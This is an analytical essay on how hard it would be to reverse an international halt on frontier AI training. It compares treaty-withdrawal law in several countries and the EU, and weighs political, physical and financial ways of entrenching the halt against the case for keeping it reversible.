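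In *The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law*, Cope, Verdier and Versteeg (2021) find that legal tradition and colonial history explain most of the rules on treaties in their later data on 108 countries, while a wish to look credible explains little. A strict exit rule is therefore weak evidence that a country takes its promises seriously. An inherited rule could still make those promises more reliable, but other governments would have to look at how it works in practice.

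| Country | Who must approve joining | Who must approve leaving | Has a court stopped an exit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, for important treaties | The same body | No |
| Russia | Both houses of parliament and the president, for important treaties | The same, but the president can suspend a treaty first | No |
| United Kingdom | The government, unless the House of Commons objects | The government, unless leaving would itself change domestic law | Yes, until Parliament voted |
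| South Africa | Both houses of parliament, for most treaties | Both houses, under a 2017 ruling | Yes |
| Philippines | The president and two thirds of all senators | The president, with some exceptions | No |

### China

Article 67 of China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify and end treaties. The committee has about 170 members and meets roughly every two months, while the full congress usually meets once a year. Under Article 19 of the country's 1990 *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties*, leaving a treaty follows the same procedure as joining it. This is close to the mirror principle that Harold Koh proposed for the United States. On paper, a Chinese president has less freedom to leave a treaty than an American president.

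In China, a halt would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee, since the 1990 law requires its approval for political treaties and for those that conflict with existing statutes. Regulations announced in 2022 also require officials to report any treaty that affects vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding it. Article 9 of the 2023 foreign relations law (China Daily, *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, 2023) puts policy under a "central leading body for foreign affairs", a party commission led by Xi Jinping. The party would decide whether to leave, and the Standing Committee would then give that decision legal form.

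That second step can be quick. On 3 April 1979 the Standing Committee decided not to extend China's 1950 alliance with the Soviet Union, and the foreign minister told the Soviet ambassador the same day. No court could have delayed it. Chinese courts cannot overturn the Standing Committee's decisions, and the statute on suing the government excludes acts of state in foreign affairs.

China's constitution does not specify how treaties rank against statutes, or whether courts may apply them directly. Some statutes settle the question for their own subjects, such as the civil procedure law, which generally gives treaties priority when the two conflict. For arms control, China writes separate domestic rules. The State Council, its cabinet, issued regulations on dangerous chemicals in December 1995, a year before the legislature's Standing Committee approved the Chemical Weapons Convention. The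 State Council can amend such regulations by itself. If China carried out a halt through regulations alone, the cabinet could therefore raise the compute limit without a vote in the legislature, which would be required to change a ban in the criminal law.

A published Standing Committee decision would show foreign governments that the party leadership had endorsed the halt, and the form of the domestic ban would show them which body could loosen it. But the committee's approval would not be evidence that anyone in China could later block an exit. The committee does very occasionally resist. In April 1999 a fuel tax bill fell one vote short there, though it passed six months later. The committee would be much less likely to resist a treaty exit that the top leaders had already decided on. China has also stayed in the main arms control treaties it has joined, but its leaders may simply have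 wanted to stay, so this is little evidence of how the law would work if they wanted to leave.

### Russia

Russia's 1995 treaty law also requires a federal law to end any treaty that parliament approved by federal law. In urgent cases the president may suspend such a treaty immediately, but he must inform both houses and send them a bill.

Vladimir Putin announced the suspension of the New START nuclear treaty on 21 February 2023. Both houses of Russia's parliament approved it the next day, and he signed the law on 28 February. The law let the president alone decide whether to resume participation. Withdrawal would have required three months' notice. The treaty had no clause allowing suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid, but Russia stopped sharing data and kept inspectors out until the treaty expired in February 2026. A party to a halt could likewise shut out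 inspectors within days while remaining a member, unless the agreement treated suspension as withdrawal.

Russia revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty within four weeks of Putin raising the idea on 5 October 2023. The lower house approved the bill on 18 October, the upper house approved it a week later, and Putin signed it on 2 November (Meduza, *Putin signs law revoking Russia's ratification of Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2023). The votes were 415 to 0 and 156 to 0 (Kuramitsu, *Russia 'Deratifies' Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2023). The bill deleted the article on ratification from the 2000 law that approved the treaty (ICAN, *Russia revokes ratification of nuclear test ban treaty CTBT*).

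Russia revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty but remained a signatory. It promised to keep running its 30 monitoring stations, which gave it continued access to data from more than 300 stations worldwide. Russian officials also said they would keep observing a moratorium on tests. No country had revoked its ratification of this treaty before, but the legal effect was limited because the treaty had never entered into force. The episode still suggests that a government might try to drop the main obligation of a halt while keeping its access to what inspectors learn about other countries.

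Donald Trump took the United States out of the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 on his own, despite a statute that required earlier notice to Congress. Vladimir Putin took Russia out in 2021 with a law that both houses of parliament had passed. There is no sign that requiring parliament's approval made it any harder for Russia to leave.

### The United Kingdom

British ministers make and leave treaties under the royal prerogative, powers they exercise in the Crown's name without Parliament's permission. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 lets Parliament delay joining a treaty but does not cover withdrawal. Ministers must normally put a treaty before both houses for 21 sitting days, and they cannot ratify it if the House of Commons votes against it in that time. They can then explain why they still want to ratify, which starts another 21 sitting days in which the Commons can object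 again. Parliament never has to vote in favour, so Cope and colleagues class Britain as a borderline case of parliamentary approval.

The Supreme Court has restricted ministers' power to withdraw from a treaty. After British voters chose to leave the European Union in June 2016, the government planned to give formal notice under the prerogative. Gina Miller, a businesswoman, and others sued, and in January 2017 the court ruled by 8 to 3 that ministers needed an act of Parliament. Leaving would remove rights that people held under the 1972 statute that made EU law part of British law, and the court held that only Parliament could make such a change. Parliament passed a two-clause act within two months, and the government gave notice on 29 March.

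The *Miller* ruling did not change the government's general power to withdraw from treaties, as McLachlan notes. Whether the ruling would protect a halt depends on how Parliament wrote the domestic law. If a statute banned training runs above 10^24 operations and did not mention the halt agreement, withdrawing from the agreement would not change British law, so ministers could probably withdraw without asking Parliament. If the statute instead applied whatever limits the agreement set from time to time, as the European Communities Act 1972 did with EU law, withdrawing would change British law, and ministers would probably need an act of Parliament.

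In Britain, as in the United States, only a free-standing ban would be sure to outlast an exit from the agreement. Unlike in the United States, though, a linked ban would make it harder to leave. Parliament could get both advantages by passing a free-standing ban with a clause that forbids ministers to leave the agreement without a further act. A government with a Commons majority could still repeal both the ban and the clause.

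### South Africa and the Philippines

South Africa and the Philippines both decided to leave the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, lets a member leave on a year's notice. South African judges ruled in time to stop their country's exit, but Philippine judges did not.

In October 2016, South Africa's government gave notice that it would leave the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), without asking parliament. It had been criticised for failing to arrest Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, whom the ICC wanted, when he visited in 2015. South Africa's constitution requires both houses of parliament to approve most treaties but does not mention leaving them. On 22 February 2017 the High Court held the notice unconstitutional and invalid. It reasoned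 that parliament's power to approve a treaty includes the power to undo that approval, and that ministers who ended legal rights and duties alone would be exercising legislative power. The government revoked the notice on 7 March, seven months before it would have taken effect. It later sent parliament a bill to authorise leaving, but the bill never passed.

The ruling worked because the government obeyed it and the withdrawal had not yet taken effect. Once it had, the Vienna Convention would not have helped. The convention sometimes lets a country escape a treaty that its government joined in obvious breach of a fundamental domestic rule, but it has no matching exception for leaving one. As Woolaver points out in *Domestic and International Limitations on Treaty Withdrawal*, South Africa's ICC membership might have been invalid if its government had skipped parliament when joining, but skipping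 parliament when leaving would not have affected the exit's validity under international law.

Judges can sometimes use the treaty itself to block a withdrawal. In 2012 Panama's Supreme Court stopped the government from leaving the treaty that created the Central American Parliament. The treaty had no withdrawal clause, the judges found no implied right to leave, and Panama's constitution requires the country to respect international law. The same argument would fail under the MIRI draft, which expressly allows withdrawal.

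In the Philippines, President Rodrigo Duterte gave notice of withdrawal from the ICC in March 2018, a month after its prosecutor began examining killings in his campaign against drugs. The constitution requires two thirds of all senators to approve a treaty but, like South Africa's, does not mention exit. Opposition senators and others asked the Supreme Court to intervene. It heard arguments in 2018 but did not rule until 16 March 2021, two years after the exit took effect, when it unanimously dismissed the case, mainly because there was no longer a live dispute. The senators' case was also weaker because the Senate as a body had not challenged Duterte, much as Congress's silence had weakened the case in *Goldwater*.

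The Philippine court did offer guidance for later exits. A president may not withdraw from a treaty alone if the country joined it under an act of Congress, or if the Senate made its consent conditional on having a say in withdrawal. For a halt, Congress could pass the ban and authorise joining the agreement in the same act, and the Senate could add the condition when it consented. A future president could still ignore these limits and hope that the courts are again slow to rule.

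Withdrawing the Philippines from the ICC did not protect Duterte from prosecution there. According to the ILA Reporter, the court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed while a country was a member. Philippine police arrested him in March 2025 and put him on a plane to The Hague. A halt agreement could likewise preserve penalties for training runs that began before a withdrawal took effect, so that a developer could not start early and rely on the withdrawal to avoid them.

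Swaine suggests that treaties could require a departing government to disclose its authority under domestic law to withdraw. This would be easier to negotiate than requiring a particular vote in each country, because the parties to a halt would have different constitutions. It would also give legislators and judges a specific claim to contest during the notice period.

### A halt in European Union law

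The 27 EU members could each join a halt, but the EU could also impose one through a regulation. A regulation applies in every member state without national legislation and overrides national statutes that conflict with it. A new French government that opposed the halt could not repeal it. If the French parliament permitted large training runs anyway, French judges would have to disregard that law, and the European Commission could take France to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. The EU's AI Act of 2024 already places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

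Repealing the regulation would require a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the European Parliament and at least 15 national governments representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Four governments representing more than 35 percent could block it. A single hostile government would therefore struggle to get the regulation repealed, but repeal would be easier if opinion shifted across Europe. In November 2025, less than 16 months after the AI Act entered into force, the Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's main obligations.

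A ban in the EU's founding treaties would be much harder to reverse, because every member state has to ratify a change to them. For the same reason, any one government could stop the ban from being added.

Military AI would be the main gap in an EU regulation. The founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military or security purposes. The regulation could stop a French company from training a frontier model for sale but probably could not stop the French armed forces from training one. France itself would have to promise in the halt agreement that its armed forces would not do so.

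If the EU and its members all signed the agreement, they might not all leave together. They had all joined the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, but France, Germany and Poland left separately in 2023. The EU gave notice in June 2024, after its governments and the European Parliament approved. A member that left a halt separately would still be bound by any EU regulation on the halt, and by the agreement itself in areas where the EU had the power to join for all its members.

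The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. Such survival clauses are common in investment treaties, and a halt agreement could use one to keep inspections going after a country withdraws. But investors enforce these clauses by claiming compensation before arbitrators, and few private parties would have a similar financial reason to enforce a halt.

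A member state could escape EU law entirely only by leaving the union. Article 50 of the EU treaty, reproduced in EPRS's *Article 50 TEU* (2016), lets each member decide to leave "in accordance with its own constitutional requirements". Britain left almost three years after giving formal notice. A departing country would also lose its place in the single market, which would be a strong deterrent to leaving just to permit a training run.

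### When one side can leave more easily

Suppose the US Congress had protected the halt with a law like the one restricting withdrawal from NATO, while China's leaders needed only a Standing Committee vote to leave. If China gave 12 months' notice under the MIRI draft, a US president who wanted to leave in response would have to wait 180 days before giving notice, and would also need approval from Congress or the Senate. China would be free of the treaty at least six months before the US. If China had kept 100,000 H100s despite the duty to give them up, they could perform about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in those six months at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, or 1,500 times the threshold for banned training.

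China might also gain bargaining power without leaving. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) write in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* that withdrawal is often a last attempt to negotiate changes after other methods have failed. A threat to leave is more credible when a government can carry it out quickly. China could demand a looser limit on training, and American negotiators would have less to threaten in return because the United States could not leave without a vote at home.

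Negotiators could remove most of this advantage by letting the other parties leave on the same date as the first. Congress could waive the 180-day wait if China gave notice, and would then have up to a year to decide whether the United States should follow. Neither change would help against a country that trained a model in secret, because it would have no reason to give notice.

The United States might still gain from binding itself more tightly than China, because a strict American exit law would give Chinese leaders less reason to keep chips in reserve in case the next American election leads to withdrawal. Americans have more to fear from a private decision by a few Chinese leaders, which a stricter voting rule in Beijing would do little to prevent. American negotiators would therefore do better to use their bargaining power to seek inspections and limits built into the chips.

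Unequal commitments can also become a grievance. For 23 years Russia accepted that it had ratified the nuclear test ban treaty and the United States had not. When Putin proposed revoking the ratification, he called it a "tit-for-tat response". The law that followed left Russia with the same status as the United States.

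## The view that political support matters more than legal form

Russia's parliament approved each of Vladimir Putin's recent retreats from nuclear treaties in less than a month. New Zealand has kept its nuclear-free law for 39 years, although a bare majority in its single-chamber parliament could repeal it. Sceptics of legal form think such cases are typical, because a determined majority can get around any treaty, statute or constitutional clause by repealing it, redefining its terms or not enforcing it. They think a rule lasts if ending it would hurt groups organised enough to fight back, or would have too many other drawbacks. If the sceptics are right, supporters of a halt should worry less about its legal form and more about who will benefit from it.

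### Entrenchment without a legal barrier

Posner and Vermeule, who imagined a self-protecting ban on bicycles in a park, also suggested a simpler way to keep cyclists out, by replacing the concrete paths with gravel. Later legislators could allow bicycles again, but they would have to pay for new paths first. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, argue that politicians routinely do this sort of thing, which they call functional entrenchment. Unlike formal entrenchment, it makes change politically harder without altering the rules for repealing a law or replacing a government.

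One way to make a policy last is to strengthen allies or weaken opponents. Before the Social Security Act of 1935, older Americans had little political power. The act gave them pensions to defend and the means to organise. Franklin Roosevelt intended this, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme. In 2011, Wisconsin's Republicans weakened public-sector unions, which mostly backed Democrats, by restricting their bargaining rights. The share of public employees with union representation fell from 53.4 to 37.6 percent in two years.

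A government can also change who takes part in politics. In 1798 the Federalist Party raised the residence requirement for citizenship from five years to fourteen, partly because immigrants tended to support its rivals. The rivals won the next election and restored the five-year rule. Levinson and Sachs suggest that a coalition worried about climate change might try to drive polluting industries abroad, where they would have less influence on American politics. Driving AI developers abroad would be a bad strategy for a halt, because they might resume training in a country outside the agreement.

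The remaining method is to give decisions to a body that the next government cannot easily control, such as a central bank, a court or an international organisation. The MIRI draft does this with its technical body and Executive Council. But as Levinson and Sachs acknowledge, this works only if a later government would find it hard to take the power back, and how hard that is depends partly on legal form.

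### What happens to laws after they pass

A large majority at the start does not guarantee that a law will last. In 1988 Congress voted to extend Medicare to cover very large medical bills, by 328 to 72 in the House and 86 to 11 in the Senate. Many older people objected to the new tax that paid for it, and in October 1989 the House voted 360 to 66 for repeal, which Congress completed by the end of the year.

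The political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several major US reforms after enactment and found that the lasting ones had changed the groups they affected. Airline deregulation is his best example. After 1978, airlines built new route networks and competed on price, and the industry became too divided to lobby together for the old controls. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes in exchange for lower rates, but gave nobody a strong interest in keeping them closed, and Congress opened new ones. These case studies are better for suggesting why reforms last than for measuring how often they do.

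Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell traced the spending of every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003, and found that programmes were more likely to end when the party balance in Congress had shifted since their creation. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik cited their estimate that a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of dying or changing form in each of its first ten years. That compounds to a 34 to 40 percent chance over the decade. A halt is a ban rather than a spending programme, but its regulator would face the same risk.

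Laws that start as compromises seem to be less stable. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) tracked whether Congress later amended significant laws, and found that those made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. According to a report on the website Grantome about their follow-up project, Congress also amended laws sooner if they had passed under divided government. This fits poorly with the argument that a halt needs votes from both parties to last. But Maltzman and Shipan counted amendments that strengthened a law as well as those that weakened it, and they measured divisions within the government rather than the size of the majority.

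Scheffler (2024) describes a related trade-off in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, where choices that helped the act pass also made parts of it easier to undo. Its tax on expensive employer health plans, for instance, was not due to start until 2018. Congress postponed the tax twice and repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it. A halt that won votes by giving developers several years to prepare would also give them time to lobby for repeal.

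Ragusa and Birkhead's *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015) catalogued major repeals from 1877 to 2012 and estimated how long laws survived. Repeal was most likely when the majority party was united and had recently regained control after a long time in the minority. When Republicans took over Congress in 1995, a one-standard-deviation rise in their unity would have roughly tripled the predicted chance of repeal. The risk of repeal for a halt would therefore be greatest when a united party took power after years in opposition promising to end it.

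The sceptics can also point to *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025), which compares the three largest campaigns since 1900 to repeal domestic measures. Opponents tried to repeal Prohibition, the Affordable Care Act and section 14b of the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which lets states forbid contracts that require workers to join a union or pay it fees. They succeeded only against Prohibition, the only one of the three written into the Constitution. Three cases prove little, but they suggest that a strong legal form cannot make up for lost support.

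The best evidence on how long policies last doesn't clearly fit either view. In *How long do policy changes matter*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) studied more than 800 state policies that voters had passed or rejected since 1900, all by votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. The policies that passed had almost the same support as those that failed, so later differences between them should mostly come from the result of the vote. A hundred years later, just under 80 percent of the narrowly passed policies were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrowly rejected ones.

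Freitas-Groff found no sign that policies build their own support over time, which counts against treating Social Security as typical. He argues that many policies stay in place, whatever current voters want, because people stop paying attention after the vote. This persistence was weaker for policies that affected many people directly or had drawn heavy news coverage. There were hints that the same was true of policies that politicians could adjust by degrees, such as taxes. A limit on training compute would be easy to adjust and AI will probably stay in the news, so inattention would protect a halt less than it protects most laws.

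### Who would defend a halt

Most of the groups with a stake in a halt would have reasons to support it and reasons to oppose it.

| Group | Reason to defend the halt | Reason to abandon it |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator's staff and inspectors | Their jobs depend on it | The president appoints their boss |
| Companies selling permitted narrow AI | They face no stronger general-purpose rivals | They could earn more with better models |
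| Unions | It slows the automation of members' jobs | Some members build data centres |
| Insurers | Fewer unpredictable losses | They can exclude AI from their policies instead |
| Chip makers | They can still sell chips for running existing models | They lose sales and must accept monitoring |
| Armed forces | Rivals face the same limits | Rivals might be cheating |
| Frontier AI developers | New competitors cannot catch up | They lose their main route to growth |

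The regulator would be the most committed defender, but it could do little against a hostile president. Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by funding it through the central bank instead of annual spending acts. In February 2025 an acting director chosen by Donald Trump told its staff to stop most of their work, and that July Congress cut the bureau's maximum funding by almost half. The staff union sued, and courts delayed mass layoffs. This preserved the bureau, but employees could not make it enforce the law against their director's wishes. International inspectors would at least not depend on the president for their jobs.

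Frontier developers might defend a halt more than they expect. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models but bars them from modifying those models with more than 10^23 operations of further training. A company with a model trained on 10^26 operations would face no new rival of that size while the halt lasted. Levinson and Sachs quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who observed in 1935 that tariffs create industries that then fight to keep the tariffs. Owners of existing models might fight to keep a halt in the same way. But they would gain even more from an exemption that applied only to them, and would probably lobby for one.

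Researchers would be easier to win over. MIRI cites the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work after the Cold War. A similar programme could pay AI researchers to work on safety or on permitted medical systems. Their salaries would then depend on the halt, but a hostile government could cut the funding.

Opponents of a halt are already organised. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to back candidates who favour light regulation. A ban has more supporters than opponents, but the supporters have less money at stake. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit superintelligence. More than 100,000 people signed it, including Steve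 Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who worked for Obama and Biden. Scher and colleagues think a halt could also attract people who worry more about unemployment or misuse than about losing control of AI.

Keeping these supporters engaged for decades would be hard. Social Security pays pensioners every month, but a successful halt would mainly prevent a disaster that nobody would see. Opponents could campaign more easily on the benefits it had ruled out, such as medical advances that more powerful AI might have made possible. Unless supporters created groups that gained from the halt, opponents would probably be better organised than supporters within a few years.

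### Chips as a lock

Governments can also make a policy hard to reverse by physically removing what a reversal would need. Germany decided by law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. In 2010 a new majority extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, which was easy because they were still running. The government changed its mind after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the last three reactors closed in April 2023. Friedrich Merz had criticised the closures, and his party had wanted to look into restarting the plants, but by the time he became chancellor in 2025, the owners were dismantling them and considered a restart unrealistic.

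The MIRI draft would create similar obstacles. Owners would have to move large chip clusters into a few monitored facilities, and chip factories would have to accept monitoring or shut down. The technical body could also limit how fast chips exchange data. Such a limit would mainly hinder large training runs, which need thousands of chips in constant communication, because many existing models run well on small groups of chips. A president who wanted to resume training would first have to buy and install faster network equipment, which could take months.

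If a country left the agreement, the duty to give up its large clusters during the notice period would slow it down much more. A training run that takes twelve days on 100,000 H100s would take more than three years on the 1,000 left after inspectors had removed 99 percent of them. The country would face this delay whatever its law then allowed, provided the government had let the inspectors take the chips.

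New chips could also shorten the delay. A government could rebuild its clusters fairly quickly if factories had kept making chips for permitted uses, but if production had stopped, it would first need to reopen or build factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, took more than three years to bring its first Arizona factory into mass production.

Moving the chips into a few facilities might help a later president who opposed the halt. If the chips were scattered among hundreds of companies, the president would have to buy them or persuade the owners to cooperate. If they were all in a few known buildings, the president could send the inspectors home and take control of the sites. The halt would be much harder to reverse if many of the chips were in other countries from the start, but the US and China would both be reluctant to agree to that.

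### Money as a lock

A halt would leave companies with data centres they could no longer use as planned. At MIRI's rough 2025 prices, the chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion. The companies would probably sue under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

A ban on training might not count as taking property. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court refused compensation to a brewer whose brewery lost about three quarters of its value when Kansas banned alcohol. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the court held that the government had to pay for raisins it required farmers to hand over. Companies that had to surrender their chips would therefore have a stronger claim than companies that could keep theirs and use them to run existing models.

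Congress could choose to pay the owners anyway, to reduce opposition. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion over its nuclear closures, and they dropped their lawsuits. However, money paid at the start does little to restrain a later government, because it is gone whether or not that government keeps the halt. A payment that falls due when the halt ends would be a better deterrent.

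*United States v. Winstar* (1996) shows how a contract can create such a payment. During the savings bank crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989, and several of the banks could no longer meet their capital requirements. The Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the law but that the government had to pay damages for breaking its contracts. Levinson and Sachs point out that if damages are the only remedy, such a contract restrains a government only to the extent that paying them would hurt it politically.

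Supporters of a halt could have the government sign 20-year contracts with the companies that run monitored facilities or make inspection equipment, with large payments due if the government ended the halt early. Damages normally cover only what the contractor has lost, perhaps a few billion dollars, and a government that expected frontier AI to transform its economy or its army would willingly pay that. Courts might treat a much larger sum as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. The Treasury also pays most court judgments from a permanent fund, so members of Congress might never have to vote on the cost.

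Opponents of a halt can use contracts too. Levinson and Sachs cite a suggestion that politicians who dislike regulation could sign contracts promising to reimburse companies for the cost of future rules. An administration friendly to AI could promise to compensate data centre owners if a later government restricted training, which would make a halt more expensive to adopt.

### What legal form can still add

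The sceptics underrate what formal rules can do when the two sides are close. In July 1965 the House voted 221 to 203 to repeal section 14b of the Taft–Hartley Act, with President Lyndon Johnson's support. The following February, senators voted 51 to 48 to end a filibuster against the repeal, but ending it then required two thirds. Section 14b is still law 60 years later. The sceptics could fairly reply that the majority might have changed the Senate's rules if it had cared enough, but this means that formal rules can stop any majority that is not prepared to go that far.

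Putting a policy in a statute also gives its defenders time and a public occasion to resist repeal. Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2016 after promising to repeal the Affordable Care Act. Because the act was a statute, they had to hold votes to repeal it, and patients, hospitals and governors had months to lobby against them. The last major attempt in the summer of 2017 failed in the Senate, 49 to 51, with three Republicans opposed. If the act's insurance subsidies had rested on an executive order, Trump could have revoked it on his first day.

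To separate the two views, researchers would need to compare policies with similar support but different legal forms. This is hard because politicians choose the form, which also makes treaty data hard to interpret. State ballot measures are more promising, because voters in some states can pass both ordinary laws and constitutional amendments. If amendments and laws that passed by similar margins ended equally often after their opponents took power, the sceptics would have a strong case. Freitas-Groff found that voters repealed policies slightly less often in states where passing a measure took more than a simple majority, but the estimate is imprecise, and those policies already had more support.

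Utah and Missouri allow a small natural comparison. In each state, about 53 percent of voters approved extending Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, against the wishes of a Republican legislature. Utah's voters passed the extension as an ordinary law in 2018, and legislators replaced it with a narrower version within months. Missouri's voters put it in the state constitution in 2020. Legislators refused to fund it, but the state's Supreme Court ruled against them, and enrolment began in October 2021, three months late. Utah also got the full extension, nine months late, because the federal government would not pay its most generous rate for the narrower version.

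## The case against making a halt hard to reverse

A rule that stops a hostile government from ending a halt would also stop a government with good reasons to end it. Some critics of entrenchment want a halt but think locking it tightly into law would be undemocratic, leave the country unable to respond to cheating, or scare off other countries.

### Why should one generation bind the next?

Thomas Jefferson argued in a September 1789 letter to James Madison that no generation has the right to bind the next. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that people may use it during their lives but have no power over it after they die. From a table of deaths, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and he concluded that every law and constitution "naturally expires" after that time. People live longer now, and the same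 calculation for the United States would give a little over 30 years. A 20-year halt would fall within that limit, but one that lasted until a new generation of researchers had grown up might not.

Jefferson expected the objection that later generations can repeal any law they dislike. He thought repeal was a poor substitute for expiry, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can keep a law in force after most people have turned against it. Today, 41 senators could keep an unpopular statute in force, and 13 small states could do the same for a constitutional amendment.

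Madison replied five months later, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that the living benefit from what the dead have done and should bear some of the cost. His example was a debt incurred to repel a conquest that would have harmed many generations. He also worried that whenever the laws were about to lapse, people would fight over what should replace them and property would lose value. He preferred to assume that people consent to the laws they leave in place. But he liked Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on generations that burden their successors unnecessarily.

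A halt that prevented human extinction would be the kind of benefit Madison had in mind. Ending a halt can also bind later generations, much more tightly than any statute could, because if one government permitted a superintelligence that escaped human control, nobody could later vote to undo the decision. So Jefferson's principle counts against entrenching a halt only to the extent that the danger is small or other safeguards would work.

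Modern writers often discuss this problem through the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story as a model of rational self-restraint in 1979, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he warned against applying it to constitutions, because they mostly bind people other than those who write them. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, adds that Ulysses knew the song would cloud his judgement, whereas a constitution's framers are more like a woman who wavers between faith and doubt, settles on faith, and gives a friend the key to her library so that she cannot read anything that might change her mind. Voters who want to end a halt in 2045 may likewise be responding to evidence or arguments that its founders had not seen.

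Supporters of a strong halt can answer that some of the temptation to end it is predictable, since a government in a recession or an arms race is likely to underrate the risks of AI. This justifies rules that make a government wait and reconsider, but it is a weaker justification for rules that a calm and well-informed majority could not change after years of debate.

### If the halt is a mistake

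Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A 10 percent risk of extinction would still be enormous, but a government could reasonably want to reconsider a halt as evidence came in.

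Researchers might also find safe methods sooner than the halt's founders expected. Some hope that AI systems will soon do much of the work of alignment, or making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if developers were much more cautious than they are today, but they think betting on it would be irresponsible. If it did work five years into a constitutional halt, people could miss out on new medicines for years while supporters of AI tried to get 38 states to ratify a repeal.

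A halt could slow the research needed to end it. Some safety researchers would rather keep building somewhat stronger models under strict controls, so that they can test safety methods on those models and use them as assistants. The MIRI draft forbids new models of that size and restricts research on training methods. If these researchers are right, the restrictions would delay the evidence that could justify lifting them, and a lock would make this mistake harder to correct. Scher and colleagues also call many of the draft's numbers guesses that need further study.

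### Answering a cheat

Suppose American intelligence finds a large secret training run in China. Under the Vienna Convention, a country may be able to suspend a treaty after a serious breach by another party. But if the US Constitution banned large training runs, the government could not lawfully resume them without an amendment. Chinese leaders would know that, so the threat that the US would resume its own runs would no longer deter them from breaking the treaty.

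Some ways of strengthening a halt would make this worse. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's clusters if that country left the halt. A government that had hidden some chips could use the switch to disable its rival's known clusters and then start training.

The usual reply is that a country should not answer a dangerous training run with another one. The MIRI draft instead provides for sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on the data centre. Which response makes sense depends on whether the first country to build a superintelligence could control it. A second attempt would only add to the danger if nobody could control a superintelligence, but if the first country could, a rival that had made its own halt hard to reverse might end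 up permanently subordinate.

Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Settling that choice in domestic law decades in advance seems unwise, which is another reason to let Congress lift the ban after a proven violation.

### How an exit can make cooperation last

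Countries may refuse to join an agreement they cannot leave. In Helfer's account (*Exiting Treaties*, 2005), withdrawal clauses work rather like insurance. A government that can leave if an agreement turns out badly can more safely join it or accept stricter terms. *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (Opinio Juris, 2005) agrees with Helfer that exits can sometimes help the treaty system function. But a promise to stay means little if leaving is too easy.

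A single country outside a halt could undermine it. MIRI acknowledges that small countries may hesitate to join because monitoring is expensive for them, and that companies outside the agreement could undercut those inside. To encourage countries to join, MIRI's draft would offer members access to supervised computing power and restrict trade with countries that stay out. But its exit penalty discourages joining. A country that leaves must give up its large chip clusters, so the countries with the most chips, which the agreement most needs, would risk the most by joining.

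A fixed term can also persuade countries to join. In the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas, while African producers expected to grow. Koremenos argues that the limited term made a deal possible because everyone knew the quotas would be renegotiated. Members changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 percent. She thinks fixed terms work best when nobody can predict how an agreement's costs and benefits will change. 60 percent of the agreements in her worldwide sample faced that uncertainty, and an agreement on AI would too.

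The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more encouraging example for supporters of a lasting halt. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent, but Italy, West Germany and others objected, so it began in 1970 with a 25-year term. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A halt could also start with a fixed term and become permanent only after countries had seen the inspections work.

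Rosendorff and Milner, in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, study escape clauses, which let a country break a rule temporarily without leaving the agreement. In their model, governments set trade barriers repeatedly and cannot predict how much pressure they will face from industries at home. A government under unusually heavy pressure can raise its barriers for a while if it accepts a penalty agreed in advance. Rosendorff and Milner find that agreements with such clauses are easier to reach and last longer, provided the penalty is neither too low nor too high.

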